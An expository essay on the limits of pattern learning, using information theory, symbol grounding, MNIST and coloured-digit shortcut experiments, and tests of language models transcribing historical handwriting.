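# What pattern learning can and cannot recover from raw data: recognition and grounded meaning

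## What it means for the answer to be in the data

Statistical learning, or machine learning, is a way of building computer programs from examples. For instance, software can learn to read handwriting without a programmer writing rules for the shape of an "a". A training procedure adjusts the software on thousands of pages until its output matches the correct transcriptions. Machine translation, face recognition and chatbots use the same approach. Each program extracts regularities from data, and how well it works depends on whether the data contain the answer.

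A handwritten letter in a family archive contains the line "Anna arrives on Tuesday". The ink strokes nearly determine the letters in "Anna", and programs can now do this kind of reading at expert level. But the family has both an aunt and a niece named Anna, and the ink would look the same whichever of them the writer meant. More practice at reading handwriting would not help identify her, though a dated photograph might.

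These terms help distinguish the two tasks. The *target* is what the learner must get right, here the word or the person. The *training signal* is all the raw data, rewards and labels the learner receives while learning. A *label* is an answer that a person or an instrument has attached to an example, such as a typed transcription of a scanned line. *Form* is the observable marks or sounds of a language, apart from what they are about. *Grounding* is the connection between a symbol and the thing, experience or action it stands for, such as between "Anna" and the niece. An *anchor* is evidence from outside the data that links a pattern to what it stands for. The photograph would be one if it had a name on the back.

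### Measuring uncertainty about a target

The usual measure of uncertainty comes from the engineer Claude Shannon. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defined the entropy of a quantity Y, which takes each value y with probability p(y), as

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a choice among four equally likely options has two. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain, and uneven odds give a value between zero and the entropy of equal odds. For example, a smudged letter that is an "a" nine times in ten and otherwise an "o" has an entropy of about 0.47 bits.

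Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about the target that remains once the input X is known. To get it, take the entropy of Y for each possible input and average, weighting each input by how often it occurs:

H(Y | X) = Σ p(x) H(Y | X = x)

Mutual information is the difference, the number of bits by which knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the target:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Shannon showed that mutual information is never negative, which means that, on average, knowing X cannot make anyone less certain of Y. If the aunt and the niece are equally likely visitors and the letter holds no clue, then H(Y) and H(Y | X) are both one bit and the mutual information is zero. If the writer added that Anna would bring her schoolbooks, H(Y | X) would drop close to zero.

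A cleverer program cannot recover more from the page than this. Let Z be anything that a program computes from X without further access to Y. Then I(Z; Y) ≤ I(X; Y), which is called the data processing inequality. Z came from X alone, so someone who already has X learns nothing further about Y from Z. X and Z together therefore carry exactly I(X; Y) of information about Y, and Z by itself cannot carry more than the two together. In the letter example, the ink is the same whichever Anna was on her way, so any given program produces the same output (or the same odds of each output, if it makes random choices of its own).

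The inequality assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes it a poor guide to what real learners gain from data. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play at board games using only the rules and its own practice games. The rules already determine the best moves, so an observer with unlimited computing power would have had nothing to learn, but AlphaZero had a great deal to learn. Conversely, a good pseudorandom generator produces digits that look like coin tosses to anyone who lacks its starting number, although that number determines every digit. An answer can therefore be in the data but out of practical reach. Computation can make such an answer usable, but it cannot recover a coin toss that left no trace on the input.

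### Two ways for the answer to be absent

Three small games with cards and symbols separate the possibilities.

In the dot game, each card has a dot on its left or right half, equally often, and the target is the side the dot is on. The target has one bit of entropy, and seeing the card removes all of it, so the mutual information between the card and the target is one bit. The learner may need practice to find out that the dot's position matters and its size does not, but each new card contains all the information about that card that the learner needs.

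In the coin game, a coin toss decides whether the back of each card is red or blue, and the learner must guess the colour after seeing only the front. The mutual information between the front and the colour is zero, so the best possible guesser is right half the time. Practising on a million cards with their colours revealed would not improve the next guess.

In the day-night game, a circle and a square always alternate. One means "day" and the other "night", and the learner must say which is which. After a few symbols, the learner can predict all the rest without error. But the sequence would look the same if the two meanings were swapped, so the learner still lacks one bit of information, however long the sequence runs. If the learner looks out of the window once while the circle is showing, it gets that bit and can translate every symbol in the sequence.

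The coin game is a case of *missing information*, where the same input goes with different correct answers. The day-night game is a case of *open correspondence*, where the learner has the structure but nothing in the data ties its parts to what they stand for. The two games differ greatly in how much additional information the learner needs. Turning over one card in the coin game settles only that card, so a thousand cards require a thousand bits, while a thousand symbols in the day-night game require only one bit in total.

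Missing information is common in ordinary speech. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, write M for the meaning a speaker intends, U for the utterance and C for the context, and split the uncertainty that the utterance leaves:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first term on the right is the ambiguity that remains even for a listener who was there. The second is the information that context supplies and the utterance lacks. Mandarin is a test case because its speakers may drop a pronoun that the situation makes obvious, so "have chewing gum?" can mean "do *you* have chewing gum?". Cheng and Cotterell took about 905,000 short lines from television subtitles, a fifth of them with the pronoun dropped, and trained a small network to predict the intended pronoun from the internal activations of six language and vision-language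 models. From the entropies, they calculated that no method could be right on more than about 93% of the lines. Every model scored below that, and none did much better than a crude rule that copies the pronoun where there is one and otherwise guesses "I", which scores 85%.

The gap between 85% and 93% is hard to interpret, since the ceiling may not be attainable and the largest model had only 14 billion parameters. The "context" includes the earlier lines of dialogue, which a language model could read if someone supplied them. The ceiling therefore applies to a single line read alone, not to text in general.

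Open correspondence has a formal version too, in the theory of learning from a mixture of labelled and unlabelled examples. Dan, Leqi and colleagues (2018), in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning*, describe a learner that first sorts unlabelled examples into K regions and then needs labels to learn which class each region represents. Until it has labels, it can assign a new item to region 3 but cannot name the item's class. Even in the dot game, a learner without labels can make two piles but cannot tell which one people call "left". With ten classes, there are 3,628,800 ways to match names to regions, so identifying the right one takes about 22 bits of information. More unlabelled examples do not reduce that number.

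A few labels are enough. If the ten classes are equally common and cleanly separated, a learner that receives labels for random examples needs about 29 on average to see every class at least once. Dan and colleagues prove that, for K classes, a number of labels on the order of K log K is still enough when the classes overlap and the learner's regions are only approximate, as long as the regions match the classes well enough. For two classes whose regions are fully known, *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a survey of such theorems, reports Castelli and Cover's classic result that the error falls exponentially with the number of labels, down to the error of the best possible guesser. The remaining error is due to missing information, and more labels of the same kind do not lower it.

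A target is *identifiable* from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it. Finding two different answers that would have produced exactly the same data, as the two meanings of the circle do, shows that a target is not identifiable. Whether a target is identifiable depends largely on how ambitious it is. As Cheng and Cotterell recount, E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that a learner who hears only grammatical sentences, and is never told which strings are ungrammatical, has no general guarantee of finding the right grammar. If the learner guesses a grammar that is too permissive, no sentence it hears will refute the guess. Learning from such sentences becomes conceivable again if the target is the probabilities of different sentences rather than the exact grammar.

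### When several patterns fit

Real learners have limited data, which usually fit more than one pattern. Suppose that in the dot game every left-hand dot on the practice cards happens to be red and every right-hand dot blue. "Go by position" and "go by colour" both give perfect scores, but the two rules give different answers for a new card with a red dot on the right. The learner's *inductive bias*, its built-in preference for some patterns over others that fit the data equally well, determines which rule it follows. Every learner needs one, because without any preference it would have no basis for an answer about a card it had not seen.

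Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, found this problem in robot policies, which are programs that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In some scenes, the layout of the objects was enough to identify the task, so the layout and the instruction were equally useful for predicting the correct movements during training. When they swapped the instruction in those scenes, the policy carried out the instructed task on 0% of trials. It did so on 97% of trials in a scene where only the instruction identified the task, so it was able to use instructions. A second family of policies followed the swapped instruction on 28% of trials. Xie and Alanwar attribute the difference to the training recipe.

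A bias can reliably settle a correspondence that the data leave open only if it supplies the missing information. A learner that always takes the first symbol to mean "day" will be right half the time, by luck. If its designer built in that rule because the record is known to begin at dawn, the learner will be right every time, but the designer will have supplied the missing bit. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* contains a theorem that limits such help. Running a program on one string of symbols can increase the information that string holds about another by at most roughly the length of the program. A program can add knowledge that the input lacks, but only as much as a person or earlier training has put into the program.

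### The Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary

The best-known case of an open correspondence in language comes from the psychologist Stevan Harnad, who asked readers of *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) to imagine learning Chinese using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry defines characters using other characters, so the learner could follow the definitions forever without finding out what any of the characters refer to. Harnad was arguing against the theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. The symbol grounding problem is how such symbols could have a meaning of their own, rather than only the meaning an outside reader gives them.

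Harnad considers two versions of learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary alone. He thinks learning it as a second language would be very hard but perhaps possible, since cryptologists do something similar with ancient scripts. He argues that they succeed because they already have a first language and experience of the world. He thinks learning Chinese this way as a *first* language would be impossible, and adds in a footnote that even the whole of Chinese literature would not help.

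The dictionary is a less clear case than the day-night game. The circle and the square are interchangeable, but a dictionary's web of definitions is asymmetrical, so somebody who knew the world well might match its words to things in the world. Harnad's stronger claim is about a learner with nothing to match the web against. Since 2020, when Emily Bender and Alexander Koller restated the problem for language models, people have argued about whether a program that has read most of the internet is in that position.

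Harnad's argument is easy to confuse with John Searle's Chinese Room (1980), in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that Searle's criticism applies to both neural networks and symbolic programs, while Harnad's applies only to symbolic programs. Harnad also thought the problem could be solved, with pattern learning central to the solution. A neural network would receive images of horses, with feedback on their names, until it could pick out horses reliably. It would learn stripes in the same way. "Zebra" could then be defined as a horse with stripes, and would be grounded through those two words. Each named image is an anchor, and most words don't need one of their own. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) examines how many words a person must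 already know before a dictionary can supply the rest.

Whether the answer is in the data also depends on which part of "knowing Chinese" the learner is meant to acquire. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) distinguishes inferential competence, such as giving definitions, synonyms and paraphrases, from referential competence, such as recognising a chair or fetching a hammer on request. A learner with only a dictionary could acquire much of the inferential kind. Harnad conceded something similar in another footnote, where he wrote that an engineer who can get all the performance they want from symbols alone has no reason to demand that the symbols mean anything to the machine.

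### Outside which data?

"Outside the data" always means outside a particular dataset. Photographing the backs of the cards along with the fronts would make the coin game as easy as the dot game. Adding a light sensor's reading beside each circle and square would make it possible to identify which shape goes with daylight. Millière and Buckner discuss a similar argument about chatbots, that when developers train a language model further on people's ratings of its answers, the ratings add a standard that the original text did not contain. Whether that is enough for grounding is disputed, but the ratings do become part of the training signal.

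The kind of data added matters more than the amount. Ten thousand more pages in the same handwriting would make a program better at reading "Anna" but might not show who she was. One more letter, in which the writer thanks Anna for Tuesday's visit and asks after her grandchildren, would probably be enough to show that.

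## Handwritten digits

Reading a single handwritten digit is about as close as a task with real data gets to the dot game, where each card contains everything needed to answer. Post offices and banks wanted machines that could do it, and the task is small enough to examine closely. But researchers made it ambiguous just by adding colour to the images, because the training data then no longer determined whether a learner should go by shape or colour.

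### From zip codes to MNIST

Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, took digits from zip codes on envelopes passing through the post office in Buffalo, New York. They used 7,291 handwritten digits for training and 2,007 for testing, plus some printed ones in each set, and shrank each digit to 16 by 16 pixels. They trained a neural network with 2,578 adjustable numbers, called weights, using backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to the error on an example and changes the weight slightly to reduce that error. After 30 passes through the training set, which took about three days, the network misread 3.4% of the test characters, all of them handwritten. When the network could decline to answer on 9% of the handwritten digits, its error rate on the rest fell to 1%.

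A larger collection came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had run a competition in digit reading. Entrants with error rates below 1% on samples held back from the training data did much worse on the official test. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues explain in *Learning Algorithms for Classification* that census workers had written the training digits, while uncooperative high-school students had written the test digits. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) describe the remedy in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*. Their "modified NIST" set, or MNIST, mixes both groups of writers in 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Their network LeNet-5, with about 60,000 weights, misclassified 0.95% of the test images.

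Programs have since reached an error rate of 0.18%, according to *Random errors are not necessarily politically neutral* (2020), a paper on counting Australian ballots. The usual estimate for people is 0.2%, but *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2007) notes that nobody had measured human error on the whole test set. The figures are too close, and the human estimate too rough, to show whether programs or people are more accurate.

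### Why the task suits pattern learning

People who look at a digit almost always agree on what it is, so the label depends on very little besides the image. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels of 8 bits each, or 6,272 raw bits. The label is a choice among ten roughly equally common digits, which is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Most of what is in the file, such as the thickness of the pen and the slant of the hand, is therefore irrelevant to the answer. (The 6,272 bits are a storage size. The entropy of the images is much lower, because most pixels are blank and neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.)

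The task is easy because so little of the 3.3 bits is still uncertain once the image is known. A result called Fano's inequality puts a ceiling on that remainder. If some program misreads a fraction e of the digits, then

H(Y | X) ≤ h(e) + e log₂ 9

where h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. For an error rate of 0.18%, the ceiling is about 0.025 bits, so the image supplies more than 99% of the information in the label.

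Slightly shifting, stretching or slanting a handwritten digit does not change which digit it is. LeCun and colleagues used this to make 540,000 distorted copies of their training images, each with the label of its original, and LeNet-5's error rate fell from 0.95% to 0.8%. Nobody had to label the copies by hand, but the researchers had to know which distortions would leave the digit the same.

Digits are also made of local parts. LeCun and colleagues give the example of a seven, recognisable from the end of a roughly horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the end of a roughly vertical stroke lower down. Their network has this structure built in. Its first layer applies the same detectors for simple features to every patch of 5 by 5 pixels in the image. Later layers combine the features into larger shapes, and layers in between average over neighbouring positions,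 since the exact position of a corner varies from writer to writer.

This design is a helpful inductive bias, but a program can learn the task without it. A support vector classifier with no built-in knowledge of which pixels are neighbours reached an error rate of 1.1%. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues remark that it would do just as well if the pixels were scrambled in the same way in every image. No person could read the scrambled digits, even though the scrambling destroys no information.

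Finally, examples of the same digit lie close together. The nearest-neighbour method, which has no training phase, compares a new image pixel by pixel with all 60,000 stored ones and copies the label of the most similar. It is right 95% of the time. Most of the remaining errors occur because pixel-by-pixel comparison treats two identical digits as different if one sits slightly to the left. Using a measure of distance that discounts small shifts, rotations and changes in line thickness reduces the error rate to 1.1%.

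### Grouping the digits without labels

If examples of one digit lie close together, a program should be able to sort the images into piles without being told what any of them are. A simple method called k-means, which groups images by their distance in pixels, gets only 57% of MNIST right. Ji, Vedaldi and Henriques (2018), in *Invariant Information Clustering for Unsupervised Image Classification and Segmentation*, did far better by making use of harmless distortions. They paired each image with a distorted copy of itself and trained a network to assign both to one of ten groups. If z is the group of the image and z′ the group of its copy, training maximises

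I(z; z′) = H(z) − H(z | z′)

The first term is largest when the images are spread evenly over the ten groups, which prevents the network from putting every image in one group. The second is smallest when the copy's group determines the original's group. Together they favour groups that do not depend on whatever the distortions change.

The network classified 98.4% of the digits correctly on average, and 99.2% in the version that scored best on the training objective. That is close to the accuracy of LeNet-5, which was trained with 60,000 labels, but LeNet-5 was tested on new images, while this network was sorting images it had trained on. Ji and colleagues also helped the network by setting the number of groups to ten and choosing distortions they knew would leave an image's content intact.

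However, the network outputs only a group number. Group 4 might hold the sevens, but nothing in the images links that group to the name "seven". Matching ten names to ten groups takes log₂(10!) ≈ 21.8 bits, the figure rounded to 22 earlier.

The accuracy score supplies those bits after training. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) sets out the standard procedure. The evaluator counts how many images of each true digit fall in each group, finds the one-to-one matching of groups to digits with the most agreement, and reports the share of images that agree. Ji and colleagues argue that this step is not learning, since it only stops the order of the groups from affecting the score. That is fair if the score measures grouping, but as a measure of reading, it credits the network with 21.8 bits that it never had. With the ten names assigned at random, even perfect groups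 would average 10% accuracy, the same as blind guessing.

Still, 21.8 bits is very little compared with the roughly 200,000 bits in the 60,000 labels used to train LeNet-5. One labelled image from each of nine groups would be enough to name all ten. Even without labels, codebreakers can sometimes work out what symbols stand for from their frequency and order in running text, but MNIST digits come one at a time.

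### Upside-down and ambiguous digits

A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so a reader can tell them apart only by knowing which way up the paper was. This is why people underline the 6 and the 9 on billiard balls. MNIST avoids the problem because all its images are upright. If Ji and colleagues had included half-turns among their distortions, their training objective would have pushed the sixes and nines into one group. The designers had to know beforehand that a small tilt doesn't change which digit people read, but a half-turn can.

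Other digits are ambiguous even when upright. Le Cun and colleagues examined the errors of their 1989 network and found that about half came from the earlier step of cutting the zip code into separate digits. A bad cut might leave only the vertical stroke of a 7, which looks exactly like a 1. Another quarter of the errors came from wrong labels. Some of the remaining images were ambiguous to people too, and only a few mistakes had no visible cause. More training on the same kind of data would have done little to fix most of these errors, because the information was missing from the image or the label was wrong.

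Some of the 82 MNIST digits that LeNet-5 misread were truly ambiguous, but people could easily read several of the others, which were in styles that were rare in the training set. More examples of those styles would help. *Confident Learning* (2019) found blatant errors among MNIST's training labels, although most researchers had assumed there were none.

What counts as an error depends on the target. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) ends with a dialogue in which two fictional students disagree about the target. One describes the pixels as an effect of what the writer had in mind. The other replies that image classifiers predict the labels people attach after looking at the pixels. Suppose someone means to write a 1 and everybody reads it as a 7. If the target is what readers see, the answer is 7 and the image is enough to find it, but recovering the intended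 1 may require the rest of the address.

### The coloured-digit experiment

Arjovsky and colleagues also built a version of MNIST in which shape and colour both carry information about the label. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped the labels of a random quarter of the images, so shape predicts the label correctly at most 75% of the time. Next they coloured the images green for label 0 and red for label 1, but gave the wrong colour to 20% of the images in one training set, 10% in another, and 90% in the test set. Colour therefore predicted the label better than shape during training, with 80% and 90% accuracy in the two sets, but was right for only 10% of the test images.

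A network trained in the ordinary way on both training sets together was right on 87.4% of the training images and 17.1% of the test images. A network that saw only grey images was right on 73.5% of the training images and 73.0% of the test images.

Ordinary training had worked correctly, because colour was the better predictor of the label in the training data. Over the two training sets combined, colour matches the label on 85% of images and carries about 0.39 bits of information about it, while shape carries about 0.19. Using both cannot raise accuracy above 85%, because colour is more likely to be right whenever the two disagree. The network's 87.4% is slightly higher, presumably because it memorised some of the exceptions. Nothing in the task the network was given made colour the wrong feature to use. The researchers reversed the relation between colour and label in the test set because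 they wanted the network to use shape.

Could a cleverer learner have worked out from the training images that shape was the one to trust? Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show that it could not if the two sets are pooled. They compare two ways in which the same data might have arisen:

- The label follows shape 75% of the time, and colour then follows the label, 80% of the time in one set and 90% in the other. This is how Arjovsky and colleagues made their images.
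- The label follows colour 85% of the time, and shape then follows the label, 80% of the time in one set and 70% in the other.

After pooling, both histories give the same proportions. Shape and colour both match the label in 63.75% of images, only colour does in 21.25%, only shape in 11.25% and neither in 3.75%. No amount of such data would distinguish the two histories, so the target is not identifiable. Lin and colleagues prove that for any pooled data of this kind, there is another process that would have produced the same data but in which a different feature is the reliable one.

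To show that this matters in practice, they built a second version of the experiment in which colour is the reliable feature and shape is the one that reverses in the test. The table gives the test accuracy of three methods on both versions.

| Method | Told which training set each image is from? | Shape is reliable | Colour is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
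| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL is a method for dividing the pooled images into sets automatically. It relies on the assumption that whatever ordinary training picks up most readily is the unwanted pattern. This assumption suits the original experiment but not its mirror image. A researcher who tested EIIL only on the original might conclude that it had discovered the right feature from the data, when the answer came from the assumption.

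Invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, requires a record of which training set each image came from. It searches for features on which a single classifier is best in every set. In the original experiment, colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, while shape does so 75% of the time in both, so the method favours shape. The record of sets is the additional evidence, and ordinary data preparation often discards it. Arjovsky and colleagues give MNIST as an example, because its makers deliberately mixed the writers and so discarded information about what stays the same from one group to another.

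The method still requires the wanted pattern to be the stable one, and it does not always find the stable pattern. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that the method's practical version failed on several variants of the coloured digits, most clearly when colour was the stable feature. Changing the data is simpler, if someone knows what to change. In *Through a Steerable Lens* (2025), the digits had random colours, and the classifier soon learned to ignore colour.

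### Shortcut learning

Researchers call a rule a shortcut if it works on the training data but fails in the situations people care about. An older name for this is the Clever Hans effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes Hans, a horse that appeared to understand human language but was responding to its questioners' faces and could not answer without seeing them.

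Any learner that minimised its training errors on the coloured digits would have used colour, but networks also take shortcuts when the intended pattern is the better predictor. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) used images of four shapes in four textures. The label was always the shape, and each shape usually appeared with the same texture. A small convolutional network, the same general type as LeNet, was right on 89% of images where texture and shape agreed and on under 6% where they conflicted, far below the 25% expected from guessing. A small transformer, a newer type of network, scored 100% and 4%. Both networks relied on texture even though the training images with mismatched textures showed that shape was the better predictor. Starting the training with random textures raised the convolutional network's score on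 conflicting images to 81%, with almost no loss on the others, but whoever chose that schedule already knew that texture was the wrong cue.

Two recent papers offer explanations for the preference. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds that colour accounts for about a quarter of the variation between images in a coloured MNIST much like the original, and that networks learn the features with the greatest variation early. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that a shortcut is easier to learn the more strongly it correlates with the label.

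*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a simple case. The true label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither predicts it alone, while a third input does. In a two-layer network trained by small corrections, the third input eventually suppresses the true feature, which is the difference between the first two. The third input always dominates if its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. The theorem covers only this small model, but the texture experiment shows the same tendency in networks that process images.

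Shortcuts are hard to remove after training. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that they are spread throughout the network, with early layers mostly picking up the unwanted feature and later layers mostly losing the wanted one. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) finds that they are also widespread in models trained without labels. Ji and colleagues guarded against this by applying a filter that brings out edges before grouping photographs, because the network might otherwise have sorted them by colour.

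People first studied this problem in small networks, but it persists in large ones. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that large models trained on images and text may rely on a picture's background even when the object in question is absent. Language can also help correct the problem. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), guidance from language during training made image classifiers more accurate on test images that place birds in misleading surroundings, and the networks' attention maps shifted from the background towards the bird. If nearly all the waterbirds in a training set are on water, the label "waterbird" fits the water almost as well as the bird, and a description of the bird helps show which one the label refers to.

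## Handwritten historical documents

In a handwritten letter or diary, each character belongs to a word and each word to a sentence, so someone who cannot make out the fourth letter of "arr?ves" can still read the word. A program reading an MNIST digit has no surrounding text to help it, because each digit is a separate image. Context makes old handwriting easier to read than its letters would be on their own, but it also lets a program produce a fluent transcription that differs from what the writer wrote.

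The usual score is the *character error rate* (CER), the share of characters that someone would have to change, add or remove to correct a transcription. The *word error rate* (WER) is the same measure for whole words, and is normally higher because one wrong character makes the whole word wrong. If a program reads "Anna arrives on Tuesday" as "Anna arives on Tuesday", the CER is 1 in 23, or about 4%, and the WER is 1 in 4.

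### Fifty English documents

The historians Mark Humphries and Lianne Leddy tested language models on 50 handwritten English documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, about 10,000 words in total. The documents include letters, legal papers, minutes and journals from Britain and North America. They tried to pick documents that the models had not seen in training, but they can't be sure they succeeded because the companies do not publish their training data. In their prompt, they told the model to work character by character and to keep the writer's spelling, capitals and punctuation.

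In November 2025 they ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the whole set ten times. The results appeared in *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson*, a post in Humphries's newsletter, Generative History. With every difference from the correct text counted, the CER was 1.67% and the WER 4.42%. Many of these differences were capitals and punctuation marks that are ambiguous on the page, such as a comma that might be a full stop. Without those, the CER was 0.69% and the WER 1.33%, or about one word in 75.

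The table lists the strict figures alongside others from the same post. It also includes a 2026 result for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from Google's cheaper line, which Humphries gave in a later comment in Generative History. Transkribus is the best-known specialised program for reading historical handwriting.

| Reader | CER | WER | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.67% | 4.42% | The 50 documents |
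| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.99% | 6.92% | The 50 documents |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.28% | 9.03% | The 50 documents |
| Transkribus, as supplied | 8% | 20% | English documents |
| Transkribus, after dozens of sample pages | about 3% | 6–8% | Handwriting, with wide variation |
| Experienced typists | 0.95% | – | Typed text |
| Novice typists | 3.2% | – | Typed text |

Gemini 3 Pro falls between the novice and the experienced typists, but the comparison is loose because the typists, in a study from the 1980s, were copying typed pages. They would surely have made more mistakes with old handwriting. A proper test of "expert level" would require human transcribers to work on the same 50 documents, and Humphries and Leddy do not report one. A documentary editor who also tried Gemini 3 gives their general finding some independent support, reporting in *Gemini as Transcriber?* that its handwriting recognition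 is very good.

### Why the errors look right

Most of Gemini's errors come from tidying up the text, whereas typists' errors are mostly wrong keystrokes. According to Generative History, 61% of Gemini's errors replaced what was on the page with something more probable, such as a corrected spelling or a standardised capital letter.

A formula from probability theory shows why a good reader is prone to this. If x is the image and t a possible transcription, then

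P(t | x) ∝ P(x | t) P(t)

The first factor on the right is how well the transcription explains the marks on the page. The second is how likely anyone was to write those words in the first place. Suppose the ink fits "Mooss" 20 times better than "Moose", but "Moose" is 1,000 times as common in the text a model learned from. Multiplying the two factors makes "Moose" 50 times as likely. Training on huge amounts of text gives a language model strong expectations about which words people write, though the model does not work through this formula explicitly. Those expectations help it read many smudged words correctly, but they cause errors when a writer did something unusual.

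Learned patterns are of little use for names and numbers. *Has Google Quietly Solved Two of AI’s Oldest Problems?*, by Humphries in Generative History, gives examples such as whether a letter came from Richard Darby or Richard Derby, and whether a bill was for 339 dollars or 331. Neither option is much more likely than the other, so only the ink can show which is right, and if the ink is unclear, the information is missing. Dates in a journal are an exception because they run in order. Only 6% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors were in names and numbers, but historians depend on these details, and a wrong year looks as plausible as the right one.

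Humphries used to improve transcriptions by asking a second model to correct the first. That stopped working as the models got better, because the second model now introduces about as many errors as it fixes. Generative History's 2026 post *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* describes using disagreements between models to choose which places to check. Gemini 3 Pro's transcription contained 139 errors, not counting capitals and punctuation. Humphries compared it with transcriptions by Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 and found 374 places where either differed from it. Checking those places, about 4% of the text, against the images exposed 106 of the 139 errors. Correcting them lowered the word error rate, again without capitals and punctuation, to 0.33%.

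All three models made the same mistake in each of the 33 remaining cases. About a third of these errors were modernised spellings, such as "Moose" for the original "Mooss". Another third were mostly page numbers and words on damaged parts of the page, where the models often differed from the correct text only in how they marked the gap. Three were misread dates or numbers, and the rest included a few small insertions and deletions.

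Comparing models exposes mistakes they make independently but not a bias they share, and models trained on similar text will all tend toward "Moose". The comparison also doesn't show which model is right when they disagree. A person found that out by looking at the page again.

Humphries and Leddy found no invented passages in their tests. Other researchers, using different models and worse images, have found many. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested 18 systems or configurations on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship. Most of the pages are typewritten, but the images come from poor microfilm. For privacy reasons, they used only models they could run on their own computers. The best of these, a version of Qwen 3.6, had a median CER of 1.72% and a mean of 11.17%, because it read most pages almost perfectly and failed badly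 on a few.

Where a patch of the page had no readable text, most of the models wrote plausible words, although their instructions were to mark such text as illegible. Different models wrote different words, which suggests that the words came from the models' expectations and not from the image. Some models also added people to lists of names, or replaced one person or country with another. Most of these substitutions happened where the page was legible. By the formula above, clear text should outweigh almost any expectation, so in those cases the models failed to use information that was on the page.

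Replacing one name with another changes only a few characters, so it barely affects the character error rate (CER). But in an archive that people use to investigate human rights abuses, it could be the most serious error on the page.

Programs without strong expectations about language make different mistakes from programs that have them. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026) compares a Qwen model with TrOCR, a program built for reading text. TrOCR's errors tended to follow the shapes of the letters, while Qwen often replaced an unclear word with a plausible one. Many of the errors from both were real words, so counting such errors did not distinguish the two. The researchers found the difference only by examining how individual errors arose.

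### The sugar loaf

Knowledge of the world can also make a reading better. In October 2025, Google's AI Studio was occasionally showing users answers from an unreleased model, which turned out to be an early version of Gemini 3. Humphries gave it a page from the 1758 daybook of a merchant in Albany, New York, and asked for an exact transcription. One line recorded the sale of a loaf of sugar, which merchants then sold as a hard cone:

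To 1 loff Sugar 145 @ 1/4 0 19 1

The model wrote "14 lb 5 oz" where the clerk had written "145".

The price, 1/4, means 1 shilling and 4 pence, and the last three figures are a total of 0 pounds, 19 shillings and 1 penny. There were 12 pence in a shilling, so:

- the price is 12 + 4 = 16 pence
- the total is 19 × 12 + 1 = 229 pence
- the quantity is 229 / 16 = 14.3125, or 14 5/16

There are 16 ounces in a pound, so if the price of 1s 4d (16 pence) is per pound, each ounce cost a penny and 229 pence bought 229 ounces of sugar, or 14 lb 5 oz. The obvious alternatives do not fit the total. At that price, 145 pounds would have cost £9 13s 4d, and if 1s 4d had been the price of the whole loaf, it would also have been the total.

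The weight was therefore on the page twice, once in the unclear "145" and once in the price and total. But only a reader who knows how the old money worked and that merchants priced sugar loaves by weight can calculate it from the price and total. That knowledge narrows several possible readings of "145" to one. Context helps a listener in the same way in Cheng and Cotterell's analysis, except that here the context is general knowledge about eighteenth-century trade.

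The model's answer was wrong as a transcription, because Humphries had asked for the text exactly as written and the clerk wrote neither "lb" nor "oz". An editor would put such additions in brackets. Replacing what is written with what makes sense also turns "Mooss" into "Moose". The total on the sugar line provides a check on the model's reading of that line, but nothing similar supports "Moose".

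The result was also a single observation. Humphries reloaded AI Studio hundreds of times and never got the unreleased model on that page again, so nobody knows how it arrived at the answer. The model may not have needed the arithmetic. A reader of Generative History thought the gap between the 4 and the 5 was slightly wider than between the 1 and the 4. If so, a model with sharp enough vision could have just read "14 5". There is also a tiny mark above the 1 that might stand for "pounds".

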